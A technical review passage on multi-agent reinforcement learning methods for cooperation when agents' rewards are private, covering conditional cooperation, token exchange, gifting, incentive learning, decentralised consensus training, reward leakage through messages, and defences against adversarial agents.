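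The winning entry used a separate set of hand-written rules for each game, with no learning, and a standard search algorithm to find routes around the map. In Cleanup, the focal agents walk to the west wall and line up. At step 35, the two nearest the water become cleaners and the others leave to eat. A cleaner stops cleaning once it has seen enough other players in the water. This works well when the other players are bots that reciprocate, because they join in after the focal agents start cleaning, and the focal agents can then leave to eat apples.

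In the territory game, the agents begin with a fixed sequence of turns and beam shots. A neighbour that doesn't perform the same sequence must be a bot, and the agents treat it as an enemy. Trivedi and colleagues show video frames from a game with two focal agents and one bot. The focal agents kill the bot and then divide the land peacefully.

These agents needed no access to anyone's reward, in training or afterwards. They cooperated by recognising their own side, and the scoring gave them no reason to cooperate with anyone else. The organisers had defined cooperative intelligence as reaching one's goals in ways that also promote social welfare, yet they ranked entries on focal return alone. They found that teams with high focal returns often left the bots with low returns, especially when the policies were hand-written. In future they would use several measures of welfare, and would rank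 teams game by game so that no team could win by excelling at only a few games.

One of the top six teams did train on the sum of all rewards, using the value decomposition method of Sunehag and colleagues. Its agents at first trained only with cooperative partners and learned bad habits in Cleanup and the berry game. The team then added scripted players that went around collecting, including a selfish one in Cleanup, and reports that performance improved. This is weak evidence that prosocial agents perform worse when they train only with each other, because the team gives no controlled comparison and its agents also relied on hand-written strategies. One of those strategies failed in the berry game because the team had mixed up red and blue.

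### Do high scores reflect cooperative ability?

Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, went back to the contest results to find out what the best entries were good at. The organisers had labelled each scenario with the social demands it makes, such as reciprocity or following a convention. Tešić and colleagues kept seven of the sixteen labels and estimated, for each entry, an ability $\theta_j$ to meet each demand $j$ and a base rate $\rho$ that applies when a demand is absent. The predicted score in a scenario is

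$$\Lambda = \prod_{j=1}^{7}\left[(1-\delta_j)\rho + \delta_j\theta_j\right]$$

where $\delta_j$ is 1 if the scenario makes demand $j$ and 0 if it does not. Because the terms multiply, strength in one ability cannot make up for weakness in another.

The winning team's top entry has an estimated base rate of 0.84 and an estimated reciprocity ability of 0.42. Its predicted score is 0.29 in a scenario with none of the seven demands and 0.14 in one that demands only reciprocity. An entry from a lower-ranked team has an estimated base rate of 0.81 and an estimated reciprocity ability of 0.82, so its predicted score is 0.23 in both scenarios. The winning entry scores higher overall if enough scenarios don't demand reciprocity.

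Higher-scoring entries tended to have higher base rates, while some lower-scoring ones did better on reciprocity and on following conventions. Tešić and colleagues think it plausible that the top-scoring entries, including some with learned policies, gained much of their lead in situations where cooperation brought no benefit.

The ability estimates are weaker evidence of prosocial skill than their names suggest. Tešić and colleagues kept only the demands that were associated with lower scores, and some of those appear in just a few scenarios. One of the seven, "visitor", describes the make-up of the group and isn't obviously a prosocial skill. The model also doesn't account for which game a scenario belongs to. In Trivedi and colleagues' separate analysis of eight entries, the winner did worst of the eight at the Prisoner's Dilemma, where its rules are to collect "defect" tokens and play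 whoever is nearest. Its low estimate for reciprocity may largely reflect bad play in that one game.

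## Cooperating on one's own reward alone: conditional cooperation and token exchange

An agent that reciprocates needs to tell whether its partner is cooperating. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, it can copy the partner's last move, a strategy called *tit-for-tat*. In a game played on a map, the partner may be out of sight, and a single step to the left is neither cooperation nor defection. But the agent always receives its own reward. *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) introduces *consequentialist conditional cooperation* (CCC), in which an agent decides whether to cooperate from that reward alone.

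### Two policies and a threshold

In the game *Fishery*, two agents live on opposite sides of a lake and cannot see across it. Young fish appear on each side and mature as they swim to the other. A young fish is worth 1 to the agent that catches it and a mature fish is worth 3, so an agent cooperates by letting young fish swim across.

A CCC agent learns two policies in separate training runs. In the selfish run, each player learns from its own reward, which produces the policy $\pi^D$. In the prosocial run, each player learns from its own reward plus its partner's, which produces $\pi^C$. Each player therefore has full access to its partner's reward during prosocial training.

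Let $\rho_{CC}$ be the agent's average reward per step when both players use $\pi^C$, and $\rho_{CD}$ its average when it uses $\pi^C$ and its partner uses $\pi^D$. The threshold lies between them:

$$T = (1-\alpha)\rho_{CC} + \alpha\rho_{CD}$$

A larger $\alpha$ makes the agent more lenient. During a game, the agent tracks its average reward so far. It plays $\pi^C$ while that average is above $T$ and $\pi^D$ otherwise.

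Suppose one fish appears on each side every ten steps, and ignore the time it takes to swim across. Two cooperators each catch only mature fish and average 0.3 per step. When a cooperator faces a defector, the defector eats every fish before it can cross, so the cooperator gets nothing and the defector averages 0.4. Two defectors average 0.1 each. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the threshold is 0.15.

After 100 steps of mutual cooperation, the agent has 30 points. If its partner then starts eating the young fish, the agent's total stays at 30 while its average falls to 0.15 at step 200, and the agent switches to $\pi^D$. If both defect for another 100 steps, the agent has 40 points at step 300, an average of 0.13. To restore cooperation, the partner has to let its fish go while the agent keeps eating everything. The agent then earns 0.4 per step, and its average passes 0.15 again after just over 20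 steps. Peysakhovich and Lerer call this "giving flowers to apologize."

The example also shows that the agent can be slow to respond. If the partner had cooperated for 1,000 steps before defecting, the agent would have taken another 1,000 steps to respond. A smaller $\alpha$ shortens the delay. At $\alpha = 0.05$ the threshold is 0.285, and after 100 steps of cooperation the agent reacts within six steps of defection. But real fish arrive at random, so a chance run of steps with few fish could also trigger the switch.

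To allow for bad luck, Peysakhovich and Lerer simulate many games between two cooperators and replace $\rho_{CC}$ with a low percentile of the agent's total reward at each step. In their Fishery example, they use the 10th percentile and $\alpha = 0.05$. Their tournament agents ran 32 simulated games of each kind alongside the real one, though a designer could compute the thresholds beforehand. The deployed agent would then need two networks, a list of thresholds and its own running total. It never needs its partner's reward, but unlike a policy that takes in only images, it needs its own reward at every step.

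The prosocial training run needs the partner's reward as well as the agent's own. If the partner's reward is private during training, the sum reduces to the agent's own reward and the run produces another selfish policy. In the example, $\rho_{CC}$ and $\rho_{CD}$ would both become 0.1, and the agent would switch between two policies that both fish greedily.

CCC has two long-run guarantees. If the partner always plays $\pi^C$, both players eventually average $\rho_{CC}$. If the partner's policy holds the agent's average below $T$, the partner eventually averages no more than it would get from mutual defection. Both guarantees assume that long-run average rewards don't depend on where the game starts. A Harvest map violates this assumption because agents that collect every apple earn nothing afterwards, even if they then cooperate.

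### Pong with rare, heavy losses

In Fishery, CCC agents cooperated with cooperators and quickly stopped defectors from fully exploiting them. Peysakhovich and Lerer then tried a version of Pong in which the player who scores gets 1 and the other loses 2. Cooperators hit the ball gently back and forth so that nobody scores. In a *risky* version, the player who concedes a point loses 20 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise, so the expected loss is still 2.

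They compared CCC with *approximate Markov tit-for-tat* (amTFT), their earlier method, which responds to the partner's actions. When the partner does something that $\pi^C$ would not do, an amTFT agent estimates how much the partner will gain from it and adds this to a running total. Once the total passes a limit, the agent plays selfishly for long enough to cancel the partner's gain.

Each cell below gives the result in standard Pong, then in risky Pong. "Safety" is what a strategy earns against a selfish player, minus what a selfish player would earn in its place. "Incentive" is how much more the partner earns by cooperating with the strategy than by defecting against it.

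| Strategy | Score against itself | Safety | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always $\pi^C$ | 0 / −0.7 | −18.4 / −23.6 | −12.3 / −12.8 |
| Always $\pi^D$ | −5.9 / −5.8 | 0 / 0 | −18.4 / −22.6 |
| CCC | 0 / −0.2 | −4.6 / −12.2 | 3.3 / −5.7 |
| amTFT | −1.6 / −3.6 | −5.2 / −3.1 | 2.6 / 2.5 |

In standard Pong, CCC did about as well as amTFT with much less computation. In 1,000-step games of risky Pong, however, a player did better by defecting against a CCC agent than by cooperating with it. A CCC agent that concedes ten points has a 35% chance of losing no reward, so it is slow to detect a defector from its own reward. An amTFT agent can respond to the attacking shot itself.

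But amTFT needs the partner's reward function as well as a view of its actions, because the agent must estimate the partner's gains, using either a learned estimate of future returns or simulated play. So amTFT, the method that worked in risky Pong, uses knowledge of the partner's rewards during the game, whereas CCC uses it only to train $\pi^C$. However, CCC is slower and can't distinguish a hostile partner from bad luck.

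People make a similar mistake. Peysakhovich and Lerer cite an experiment in which one person chooses between a die that is likely to split some money evenly and one that is likely to split it unevenly. Participants responded strongly to how the die landed, even though the choice of die is better evidence of the person's intentions.

### Tokens of thanks and complaint

Mutual Acknowledgment Token Exchange (MATE) also trains agents without using co-players' rewards. Agents learn from their own rewards plus tokens, which are small fixed rewards or penalties that they send each other. Phan, Sommer and colleagues first presented the method in 2022 and extended it in *Emergent cooperation from mutual acknowledgment exchange in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2024).

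Each agent first tests whether its situation has improved. For a reward $\hat r$, the test is

$$\text{MI}_i(\hat r) = \hat r + \gamma V_i(\text{next}) - V_i(\text{now}) \geq 0$$

where $V_i$ is the agent's own estimate of its future return. The agent passes if things have turned out at least as well as it expected. A simpler version of the test compares $\hat r$ with the agent's average reward so far.

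The exchange has two phases at every step:

1. *Request.* An agent whose own reward passes the test sends a token worth $x$ to each neighbour, as a kind of thanks.
2. *Response.* Each neighbour adds $x$ to its own reward and repeats the test. If it passes, it sends $+x$ back. If it fails, it sends $-x$.

The agent then learns from the sum of its own reward, the largest request it received and the lowest response. Because only the lowest response counts, a negative response from one neighbour penalises the agent, and the other neighbours' responses can't offset it.

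In two-player Coins with $x = 1$, both value estimates are near zero early in training, so the test amounts to checking that the reward isn't negative. If Red takes Blue's coin, Red gets 1, passes the test and sends a token. Blue loses 2, fails the test and sends no token of its own. Red's token brings Blue only to −1, so Blue sends back −1, and Red learns from $1 - 1 = 0$. If Red takes a coin of its own colour, both players send tokens and both accept, so Red learns from $1 + 1 + 1 = 3$. If neither takes a coin, each learns from 2. Taking Blue's coin is now Red's worst option, even though Red never observes how much Blue lost.

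The tokens still carry some information about private rewards. Phan and colleagues write that a fixed token does not *directly* reveal an agent's objective. But over thousands of steps, Red could learn from Blue's refusals which events Blue dislikes, though not how much it dislikes them.

MATE changes only the reward that agents learn from. The trained policy acts on the agent's own observations, so agents can stop exchanging tokens once training ends.

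### Results in three games

Phan and colleagues ran each method 20 times. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, MATE was among the three methods with the highest total reward, while agents learning from their own rewards ended up defecting. In Coins with two and four players, MATE had the highest total reward and the highest share of coins taken by the correct player.

In the version of Harvest used to test MATE, each agent has a 7-by-7 view and can exchange tokens only with agents it can see. With six agents, MATE did no better than own-reward learning, because all the methods except the simpler version of MATE learned to leave enough apples. With twelve, MATE reached the highest total and maintained it, while the other methods improved at first and then declined as agents fought over the apples.

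These results depend on using the test that accounts for future reward. With the simpler test, which uses only immediate reward, agents defected in the Prisoner's Dilemma and did worse than every other learning method in twelve-agent Harvest. An agent that strips a patch of apples earns more than its own average until the apples run out, so the simpler test doesn't detect the coming loss.

The size of the token matters too. In four-player Coins, a token of 1 worked much better than 0.25, 0.5, 2 or 4. In the example above, a token of 2 fully makes up for Blue's loss, so Blue accepts the theft. Phan and colleagues saw similar behavior, in which one agent often bribed the others to move elsewhere while it collected the coins. In Harvest, values from 0.5 to 2 worked well, but at 4 most agents earned more by sending each other tokens while doing nothing else than by picking apples.

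*MEDIATE* (Altmann, Winter and colleagues, 2024) found that a token of 1 also fails in Coins when all the rewards are scaled down. Agents did best with tokens of equal value. A pair using 1 and 2 cooperated less than pairs using 1 and 1 or 2 and 2. The paper extends MATE so that each agent adjusts its token according to its own value estimates, and the group then agrees on a common token value. The agents do this through *secret sharing*, which lets them compute an average without revealing their individual numbers. But the method assumes that the agents' value functions are broadly similar, which is hard to check when rewards are private.

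### Protocol defectors and lost messages

Phan and colleagues tested three ways in which one agent might break the protocol. It could ignore the exchange completely, send no requests, or send requests but ignore the responses. In four-player Coins, each lowered the group's total, and ignoring the exchange lowered it most, but the group still did better than own-reward learners in all three cases. In twelve-agent Harvest, a single defector made no difference, presumably because it could affect only the agents near it.

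All these defectors avoid penalties, but none sends false messages. An agent could punish its rivals by rejecting every request, or send thanks for harm it had suffered. The protocol cannot check a message against the sender's private reward, and the experiments do not show how well MATE would work if an agent lied.

In another test, each act of sending or receiving failed with a fixed probability. Groups playing Coins did worse even at a 10% failure rate. Groups playing Harvest still did well at 40%, where only 36% of requests arrive and only 13% of possible exchanges finish. At 80%, about one exchange in 600 finishes, so agents almost never receive a penalty. MATE still had the highest total reward in Harvest at that rate, but its agents divided the apples less equally than agents moving at random did.

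MATE doesn't need access to other agents' rewards, but it gives up control over the rewards agents receive. Sending a token doesn't reduce the sender's reward, so tokens add reward that doesn't come from the game. Every agent's owner must also let its learning algorithm count other agents' tokens as reward. Makers of rival cars may be no more willing to do that than to publish their cars' rewards.

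### Gifts and learned incentives

Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, object to putting co-players' rewards in an agent's objective for a different reason. They say this requires "the strong assumption that agents can be forced to be prosocial". Their agents stay selfish but can give some of their own reward to the other players, which leaves the total reward unchanged.

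In a single-round game, a gift always leaves the giver worse off, so selfish learners eventually stop giving. Wang and colleagues see this as an advantage, because gifts can influence learning without changing how the agents finally behave. They tested gifting in a Stag Hunt where hunting together is worth 2 to each player and foraging is worth 1. With a penalty of 6 for hunting alone, gifts of 10 raised the share of runs that ended in joint hunting from 8.6% to 21.4%. The share rose from 0 to 19% with a penalty of 10, but fell from 25.4% to 22% with a penalty of 2.

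The paper says gifting helps because it makes hunting less risky. That can't fully explain the benefit in a single round, because the players move at the same time and a gift doesn't depend on what the recipient does. On average, it adds the same amount to the recipient's payoff from hunting as from foraging. The benefit must come from how the agents learn, which may be why it is so limited. Gifting needs no access to anyone else's reward, but in these tests nearly four in five groups still failed to hunt together.

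In Yang and colleagues' method, *Learning to Incentivize Others* (LIO), an agent gives others rewards that depend on what they do. In two-player Escape Room, for example, one agent could give the other a reward of 2 for pulling the lever, which carries a penalty of 1, and then collect a reward of 10 at the door. Ordinary reinforcement learning struggles to discover this strategy because the recipient's behaviour changes only many updates after it receives the reward.

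An LIO agent therefore has a separate network that sets the incentives it gives other agents, based on its own observation and their actions. The agents play an episode, the recipients update their policies, and everyone plays again. The giver then differentiates through the recipients' updates to find which incentives would have raised its own reward in the second episode, minus a penalty for giving them.

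To do this, the giver has to know how the recipients learn. *D3C* (Gemp, McKee and colleagues, 2020) notes that LIO needs every other agent's policy, incentive network and return. In Yang and colleagues' decentralised version, the giver models the recipients instead, but it must still observe or estimate their observations, actions and individual rewards. Yang and colleagues argue that nobody can set incentives rationally without this information. MATE is a partial counterexample because its agents reward each other without this information, but they use a crude fixed reward. In LIO, others' rewards are not part of the agent's goal, but the agent still needs them to learn how to achieve that goal.

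The evidence for LIO in Cleanup is also weaker than it first appears. Yang and colleagues tested LIO in a simplified version where ordinary actor-critic agents fell short of the best total reward. But Gemp and colleagues report that their own actor-critic agents reached it, so that version may not be much of a social dilemma.

### Influence as a substitute for concern

The influence bonus of Jaques and colleagues replaces the co-player's reward with its behaviour. Agent $k$ earns

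$$c_k = \sum_{j \neq k} D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(a_j \mid a_k, s)\,\big\|\,p(a_j \mid s)\,\big]$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The first distribution is what $j$ is likely to do given $k$'s action, and the second is what $j$ would do on average across the actions $k$ might have taken.

This can lead to helpful behaviour. In one test, an agent could open a box that trapped another agent. Selfish agents never opened it, but agents with the bonus did in 88% of episodes, because a free agent has more ways to respond. In Cleanup, one agent learned to move only when it was going for an apple, so a co-player could tell from its movement that there were new apples out of view.

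But the bonus rewards harmful influence as well as helpful influence. Suppose a driver brakes with probability 0.9 if another car cuts in and 0.1 if it stays in its lane, and the other car does each half the time. Cutting in earns the other car a bonus of 0.37, even though the driver brakes only to avoid a crash. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that influence can be uncooperative and that the result may depend on the game.

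The independently trained version also needs more information than an ordinary camera view provides. Its policy receives the other agents' previous actions, which in the paper's first experiment included those of agents out of sight. Outside a simulator, agents would have to broadcast their actions, or the policy would have to work without some of this information. The method therefore still relies on some privileged access, even though it gives up others' rewards and, with them, a direct measure of whether anyone is better off.

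### Fining whatever hurts

An agent can also respond to harm without knowing whether the other agent gained from it. *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong et al., 2026) trains a network to predict which of a co-player's actions would most reduce the agent's own reward. The network's inputs are the agent's observation and the actions of the remaining co-players, with a blank for any that are out of view. If the network gives the co-player's actual action a higher probability than a uniform guess would, the agent treats that action as a defection. The fine for a defection increases with that probability, and the agent punishes less often if earlier fines haven't worked.

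Neither the network nor the fining rule uses a co-player's reward. In two-player Coins, groups using the method reached a total reward of 24.6, compared with 0.01 when an untrained network chose whom to fine. The method also did best in three other games. These totals leave out the reward agents lose by being fined and by fining others.

The method still depends on information about other agents. Tang and colleagues describe training as decentralised, but the critic in their formula takes every agent's observations as input, while the policy uses only the agent's own. They also set the fine to cancel a defector's gain. In Coins, for example, the fine is 1.1 and a stolen coin is worth 1. Setting the fine this way requires knowing the co-player's reward function, even if the agent never sees the co-player's rewards.

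Another drawback of judging actions by one's own losses is that an agent could fine a co-player for taking an apple that both had an equal right to, yet ignore serious harm to a third agent. The agents also need the power to fine one another, which a simulator can grant but a car on a public road does not have.

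## Maximising average return while each agent keeps its reward private

Agents can work out the average of their rewards without any of them announcing its own. If they do this while they learn, each can train on the group's average. This has the same aim as collective-return training but doesn't need a simulator to give each agent everyone's rewards. *Fully Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Networked Agents* (Zhang, Yang et al., 2018) proposes two algorithms for this, in which agents have no central controller and exchange messages only with their current neighbours in a communication network.

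### The objective and the updates

The agents may have different reward functions, but they share one goal, the average reward per step over all $N$ of them:

$$J(\theta) = \lim_{T\to\infty}\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\bar r_1 + \bar r_2 + \dots + \bar r_T}{T}\right]$$

Here $\bar r_t$ is the average of the $N$ agents' rewards at step $t$, and $\theta$ is the parameters of all the agents' policies. Zhang and colleagues prove that agent $i$ can find the direction in which to change its own policy if it knows $Q(s,a)$, the value to the whole group of taking joint action $a$ in state $s$. It doesn't need to know the other agents' policies. But $Q$ depends on every agent's rewards, and agent $i$ sees only its own.

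In the first algorithm, each agent therefore keeps its own copy of a critic for $Q$, with parameters $\omega^i$. At each step, it measures how far its own reward departs from what its critic predicted:

$$\delta^i_t = \left(r^i_{t+1} - \mu^i_t\right) + \left(Q^i_{\text{next}} - Q^i_{\text{now}}\right)$$

where $\mu^i$ is a running average of the agent's own reward, and $Q^i_{\text{now}}$ and $Q^i_{\text{next}}$ are its critic's values for the current and the next state and joint action. The agent corrects its critic by a step of size $\beta_t$ and sends the result to its neighbours. It then replaces its parameters with a weighted average of its own and theirs:

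$$\tilde\omega^i_t = \omega^i_t + \beta_t\,\delta^i_t\,\nabla_\omega Q^i_{\text{now}}, \qquad \omega^i_{t+1} = \sum_j c_t(i,j)\,\tilde\omega^j_t$$

The weight $c_t(i,j)$ is zero if agents $i$ and $j$ have no link. The correction moves each agent's critic toward that agent's own rewards, and the averaging spreads the influence of every agent's rewards across the network.

The policy update uses the agent's own critic:

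$$\theta^i_{t+1} = \theta^i_t + \beta^\theta_t A^i_t\,\nabla_{\theta^i}\log\pi^i(a^i_t \mid s_t)$$

The advantage $A^i_t$ is the critic's value for the joint action minus its average value over agent $i$'s possible actions, with the other agents' actions held fixed.

In the second algorithm, the critic estimates the values of states only. Each agent also learns a model of the group's average reward in each situation, and averages its critic, reward model and running average $\mu^i$ with those of its neighbours.

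### When the critics agree

Zhang and colleagues prove convergence under these conditions:

- Rewards are bounded, every policy gives every action a positive probability, and the agents can keep revisiting every state.
- The critics and reward models are linear functions of fixed features. All agents use the same features, and none of the features is redundant.
- The step sizes shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite. The policy's step size shrinks faster than the critic's, so that the critics can keep up with the changing policies.
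- The weights each agent applies add up to 1. The weights that the network places on any one agent's message also add up to 1 on average, so that no agent's reward counts for more than another's.
- The network is connected on average, although individual links may fail, and the weights don't depend on the latest rewards.

All the critics then converge to the same critic that a learner who saw everyone's rewards would reach. The policies converge close to a local optimum of $J$, provided the linear functions fit the true values well.

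In simulations, the agents did about as well as a central controller that received every reward, though they learned somewhat more slowly. One test had 20 agents in a randomly generated environment. In another, ten agents with neural networks each had to reach their own landmark without colliding. Both are coordination tasks without the conflict of interest found in Cleanup or Harvest. Since the objective is the average reward, problems such as credit assignment would presumably arise here too.

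### Three agents with rewards of 0, 3 and 6

Suppose agents 1, 2 and 3 always receive rewards of 0, 3 and 6. They form a chain, so agent 2 exchanges messages with both of the others, but agents 1 and 3 have no link. Because nothing else changes, it is enough to follow the running averages that agents share in the second algorithm:

$$\tilde\mu^i_t = (1-\beta_t)\mu^i_t + \beta_t r^i_{t+1}, \qquad \mu^i_{t+1} = \sum_j c_t(i,j)\,\tilde\mu^j_t$$

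All three agents start at 0 and, with $\beta = 0.1$, move a tenth of the way toward their own rewards, so their first messages are 0, 0.3 and 0.6. Zhang and colleagues suggest a weighting rule that gives each link here a weight of one third and the remaining weight to the agent's own number. Agent 1's new estimate is therefore $\frac{2}{3}\times 0 + \frac{1}{3}\times 0.3 = 0.1$. The table shows the estimates after averaging.

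| Round | Agent 1 (reward 0) | Agent 2 (reward 3) | Agent 3 (reward 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 1.46 | 1.95 | 2.45 |
| 50 | 2.48 | 2.98 | 3.48 |

With a fixed step size, the estimates of agents 1 and 3 settle half a point from 3, because each agent's own reward keeps pulling its estimate away. At $\beta = 0.01$ the gap is only 0.06, and if $\beta$ keeps shrinking as the theorem requires, all three estimates converge to 3. Without the messages, they would settle at 0, 3 and 6.

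### What a message reveals

No agent in the example sends its reward, but agent 2 can still work out agent 3's. If agent 2 knows that agent 3 started at 0 with a step size of 0.1, it can divide agent 3's first message, 0.6, by 0.1 to get the reward, 6. Zhang and colleagues used a step size of $1/t^{0.65}$ in one simulation, which equals 1 at $t=1$, so the first running average an agent sends is its reward.

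Critic parameters reveal an agent's reward $r$ in the same way. If an agent starts with all its parameters at zero, its first message is $\beta r\phi$, where $\phi$ is the list of features for the current state and action. Its neighbours can compute $\phi$ themselves, so they can solve for $r$.

To decode a later message, a neighbour also needs the sender's previous estimate. Agent 2 is agent 3's only neighbour and knows both numbers that went into agent 3's average, so it knows that agent 3 held 0.5 after round 1. When agent 2 receives 1.05 in round 2, it computes $(1.05 - 0.9\times 0.5)/0.1 = 6$, and it can repeat this in every round.

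A neighbour with less information can assume that the sender's parameters match its own. Figura, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Resilient Consensus-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, prove that if the parameters match, the neighbour can recover the sender's prediction error exactly. Adding back the prediction then gives the reward. If the parameters only nearly match, the estimate may be inaccurate, because dividing by a small step size magnifies any difference. If agent 2 made this assumption after round 50, it would estimate agent 3's reward as 10.5.

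Zhang and colleagues say that their algorithms preserve privacy because they don't require information about individual reward functions, and that the shared reward model cannot be used to recover any one agent's reward function. With three or more agents, that is a fair description of the final average, but the messages agents exchange to compute it can reveal individual rewards. With two agents, each can work out the other's reward from its own reward and the average, just as it could from the total.

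Averaging algorithms in general have the same problem. *Provably Private Distributed Averaging Consensus* (2022) notes that most classic ones require agents to share their values with neighbours. It proposes measuring the leak by how much information the messages one agent receives contain about another agent's starting value.

Adding noise makes the messages harder to decode. *Finite-Time Analysis of Fully Decentralized Single-Timescale Actor-Critic* (2022) describes a variant in which each agent multiplies its reward by $1+z$, where $z$ is random with mean zero, and the agents then average these noisy rewards over several rounds of messages. More noise gives more privacy but a less accurate average. The noise doesn't hide agent 1's reward of 0, because 0 times any multiplier is still 0. If the same situation recurs often, a neighbour that can recover the noisy rewards could also average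 out the noise.

An agent's behaviour may also reveal its reward. In *Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions in MDPs through Deception* (2024), an observer estimates an agent's reward function from its behaviour. This is a serious risk for an agent that pursues its own reward. Zhang and colleagues' method trains each agent to raise the group's average return, so an agent's behaviour should reveal more about that average than about its own reward.

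### What the agents still have to share

In Zhang and colleagues' model, agents keep their rewards private, but every agent observes the global state. The trained policy takes that state as input, so an agent still needs it after training, when it no longer needs messages or rewards. A car, for example, would have to know the position of every other car in the network, including those it cannot see.

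*Policy Optimization in Multi-Agent Settings under Partially Observable Environments* (2025) relaxes this requirement. Its agents also agree on their critic parameters, and the result stays close to what they would have learned with a full view of the state, provided the state changes slowly. Traffic often changes within seconds, so it may not meet this condition.

Both algorithms also require agents to see one another's actions during training. *Sample and Communication-Efficient Decentralized Actor-Critic Algorithms with Finite-Time Analysis* (2021) argues that actions can also be highly sensitive, and proposes an algorithm that avoids revealing actions, policies or raw rewards.

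Finally, every agent has to send its critic's parameters honestly, and the critics must share the same design. Networks with different layers or features have no matching parameters to average, so rival car makers would have to agree on a common design. This may be easier for devices that share a radio channel, because they often already follow a common standard. *Consensus-based Decentralized Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Random Access Network Optimization* (2025) applies the method to such devices. It bounds how quickly the critics converge, and reports that the devices exchange fewer parameters than they would under centralised training.

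### One agent that ignores its neighbours

The averaging step relies on every agent performing it. *Adversarial attacks in consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta, 2021) studies what happens if one agent keeps sending its parameters but ignores the ones it receives. Its critic never moves toward the others' critics, so they keep moving toward it. In the example, if agent 3 stops averaging, its estimate goes to 6, and agents 1 and 2 also converge on 6 as the step size shrinks.

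Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta analyse a discounted version of Zhang and colleagues' second algorithm that uses linear critics. They prove that every critic converges to the one that fits the adversary's rewards alone, so every agent then learns a policy that raises the adversary's return.

The attack also worked with neural networks. Five agents moved around a 6-by-6 grid, each losing reward for distance from its own target cell and for collisions. All five reached their targets when there was no adversary, but only the adversary reached its target when there was one.

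The adversary in this study maximises its own discounted return, as any selfish agent would. It could falsify its rewards, but skipping the averaging step is enough to make the other agents act to increase its return.

### Defences and their limits

Researchers call an agent *Byzantine* if it can send anything to any agent and act in any way. A common defence is the *trimmed mean*, in which an agent that may have up to $H$ Byzantine neighbours discards the $H$ highest and $H$ lowest values it receives for each parameter, then averages the rest.

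Trimming each parameter separately can still produce a bad critic. Figura, Lin and colleagues give an example with three honest agents, whose rewards in one of two states are 1, 2 and 3. One Byzantine agent sends the same two false parameters at every step. The honest agents trim the parameters they receive, but they still estimate an average reward above 3 in that state, which is more than any of them receives.

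Their alternative uses the leak to defend against Byzantine agents. From each neighbour's message, an agent estimates the single prediction error that would explain it. The agent then discards the highest and lowest of these errors and averages the rest. A Byzantine agent can therefore influence its neighbours through only one number per critic or reward model at each step, however many parameters it sends. But this defence depends on agents being able to infer roughly what their neighbours' rewards are, so it conflicts with any attempt to hide those rewards.

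The method also guarantees only that the honest agents' policies end up near a local optimum. It assumes that the Byzantine agents' policies converge and that the network is *$(2H+1)$-robust*, meaning that for any two non-overlapping groups of agents, at least one contains an agent with $2H+1$ or more neighbours outside its own group. Lee and Panagou (2026, *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*) point out that the distance from the optimum is generally hard to determine and that there is no known efficient way to check robustness.

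*On the Hardness of Decentralized Multi-Agent Policy Evaluation under Byzantine Attacks* (2024) proves that when Byzantine agents are present, no algorithm can be sure of learning values for the equal-weighted average of the honest agents' rewards. If there may be $f$ Byzantine agents, it cannot guarantee that fewer than $f$ honest agents are left out of the average entirely. When rewards are private, nobody can tell an honest agent with unusual rewards from a liar. If agent 3 honestly received 12, the true average would be 5, but dropping the highest and lowest of the three rewards would leave 3.

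Lee and Panagou assume that every agent is honest and that attackers can only corrupt messages in transit, at most $F$ of them per step. Each agent passes on the messages it receives, so its neighbours get several copies of the same message by different routes. An agent accepts a message only if enough copies match. With $F=1$, two matching copies can suffice, since an attacker can alter only one. Under these assumptions, if the network has enough routes, the agents learn exactly what they would have learned without the attack.

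In a test with ten simulated robots forming a circle, the method with one or two corrupted links matched the attack-free reward. The trimmed-mean and projection methods did worse, although the network met the projection method's robustness condition.

Relaying reduces privacy, because agents two links away also see each message. It also does not catch an agent that skips the averaging step. Such an agent sends the same parameters to everyone, so the copies match and its neighbours accept them.

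### Why a selfish agent would not take part

Zhang and colleagues assume that the agents already aim to maximise the average return, and they leave competitive agents to future work. Their method lets such agents pursue that goal without a central controller, but it gives an agent that maximises only its own return no incentive to adopt the goal.

In two-player Escape Room, for example, the average return is 4.5 whichever player pulls the lever, so a player that follows the algorithm may lose 1 while its partner gains 10. If the first player ignores its partner's messages, the partner's critic will come to estimate only the first player's return, and the partner may learn to pull the lever for it. A selfish player would therefore prefer to cheat, and its partner would have trouble noticing because it cannot see the other player's rewards.

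The method can still run in games with conflicting interests. *Fully-Decentralized MADDPG with Networked Agents* (2025) adapts it to cooperative, adversarial and mixed settings. The agents share critic parameters during training, so someone still has to ensure that they share them honestly.

A single owner can make every agent maximise the average return by installing the same software on all of them. This suits a utility that controls many devices on a power grid, or a company whose robots work at several sites and cannot send all their data to one place. Separate owners could agree to pool their earnings and split them equally, so that each owner's income would be the average reward. But someone would then have to count what each agent had earned, and would learn the rewards that the algorithm was meant to keep private.

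## Unequal reward scales and reports from nearby agents

Averaging agents' rewards, or comparing an agent's reward trace with a co-player's, assumes that a reward of 3 means the same to each agent. In *Fairness over Equality*, Demir and colleagues argue that this assumption can fail even when every agent can read every reward. They call a social dilemma *asymmetric* if two players in the same position receive different rewards, for example when both cooperate and one gets more. The human experiments they review generally found less cooperation in such games, with mixed results on which player tends to defect.

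### Five more years in prison

In their example, two prisoners choose whether to cooperate with each other or defect. The second has a prior conviction that adds five years to any sentence. Each prisoner's reward is minus the number of years they spend in prison, and each cell lists the first prisoner's reward, then the second's.

| Outcome | Original rewards | After normalisation |
|---|---|---|
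| Both cooperate | −1 / −6 | 0.67 / 0.67 |
| First cooperates, second defects | −3 / −5 | 0 / 1 |
| First defects, second cooperates | 0 / −8 | 1 / 0 |
| Both defect | −2 / −7 | 0.33 / 0.33 |

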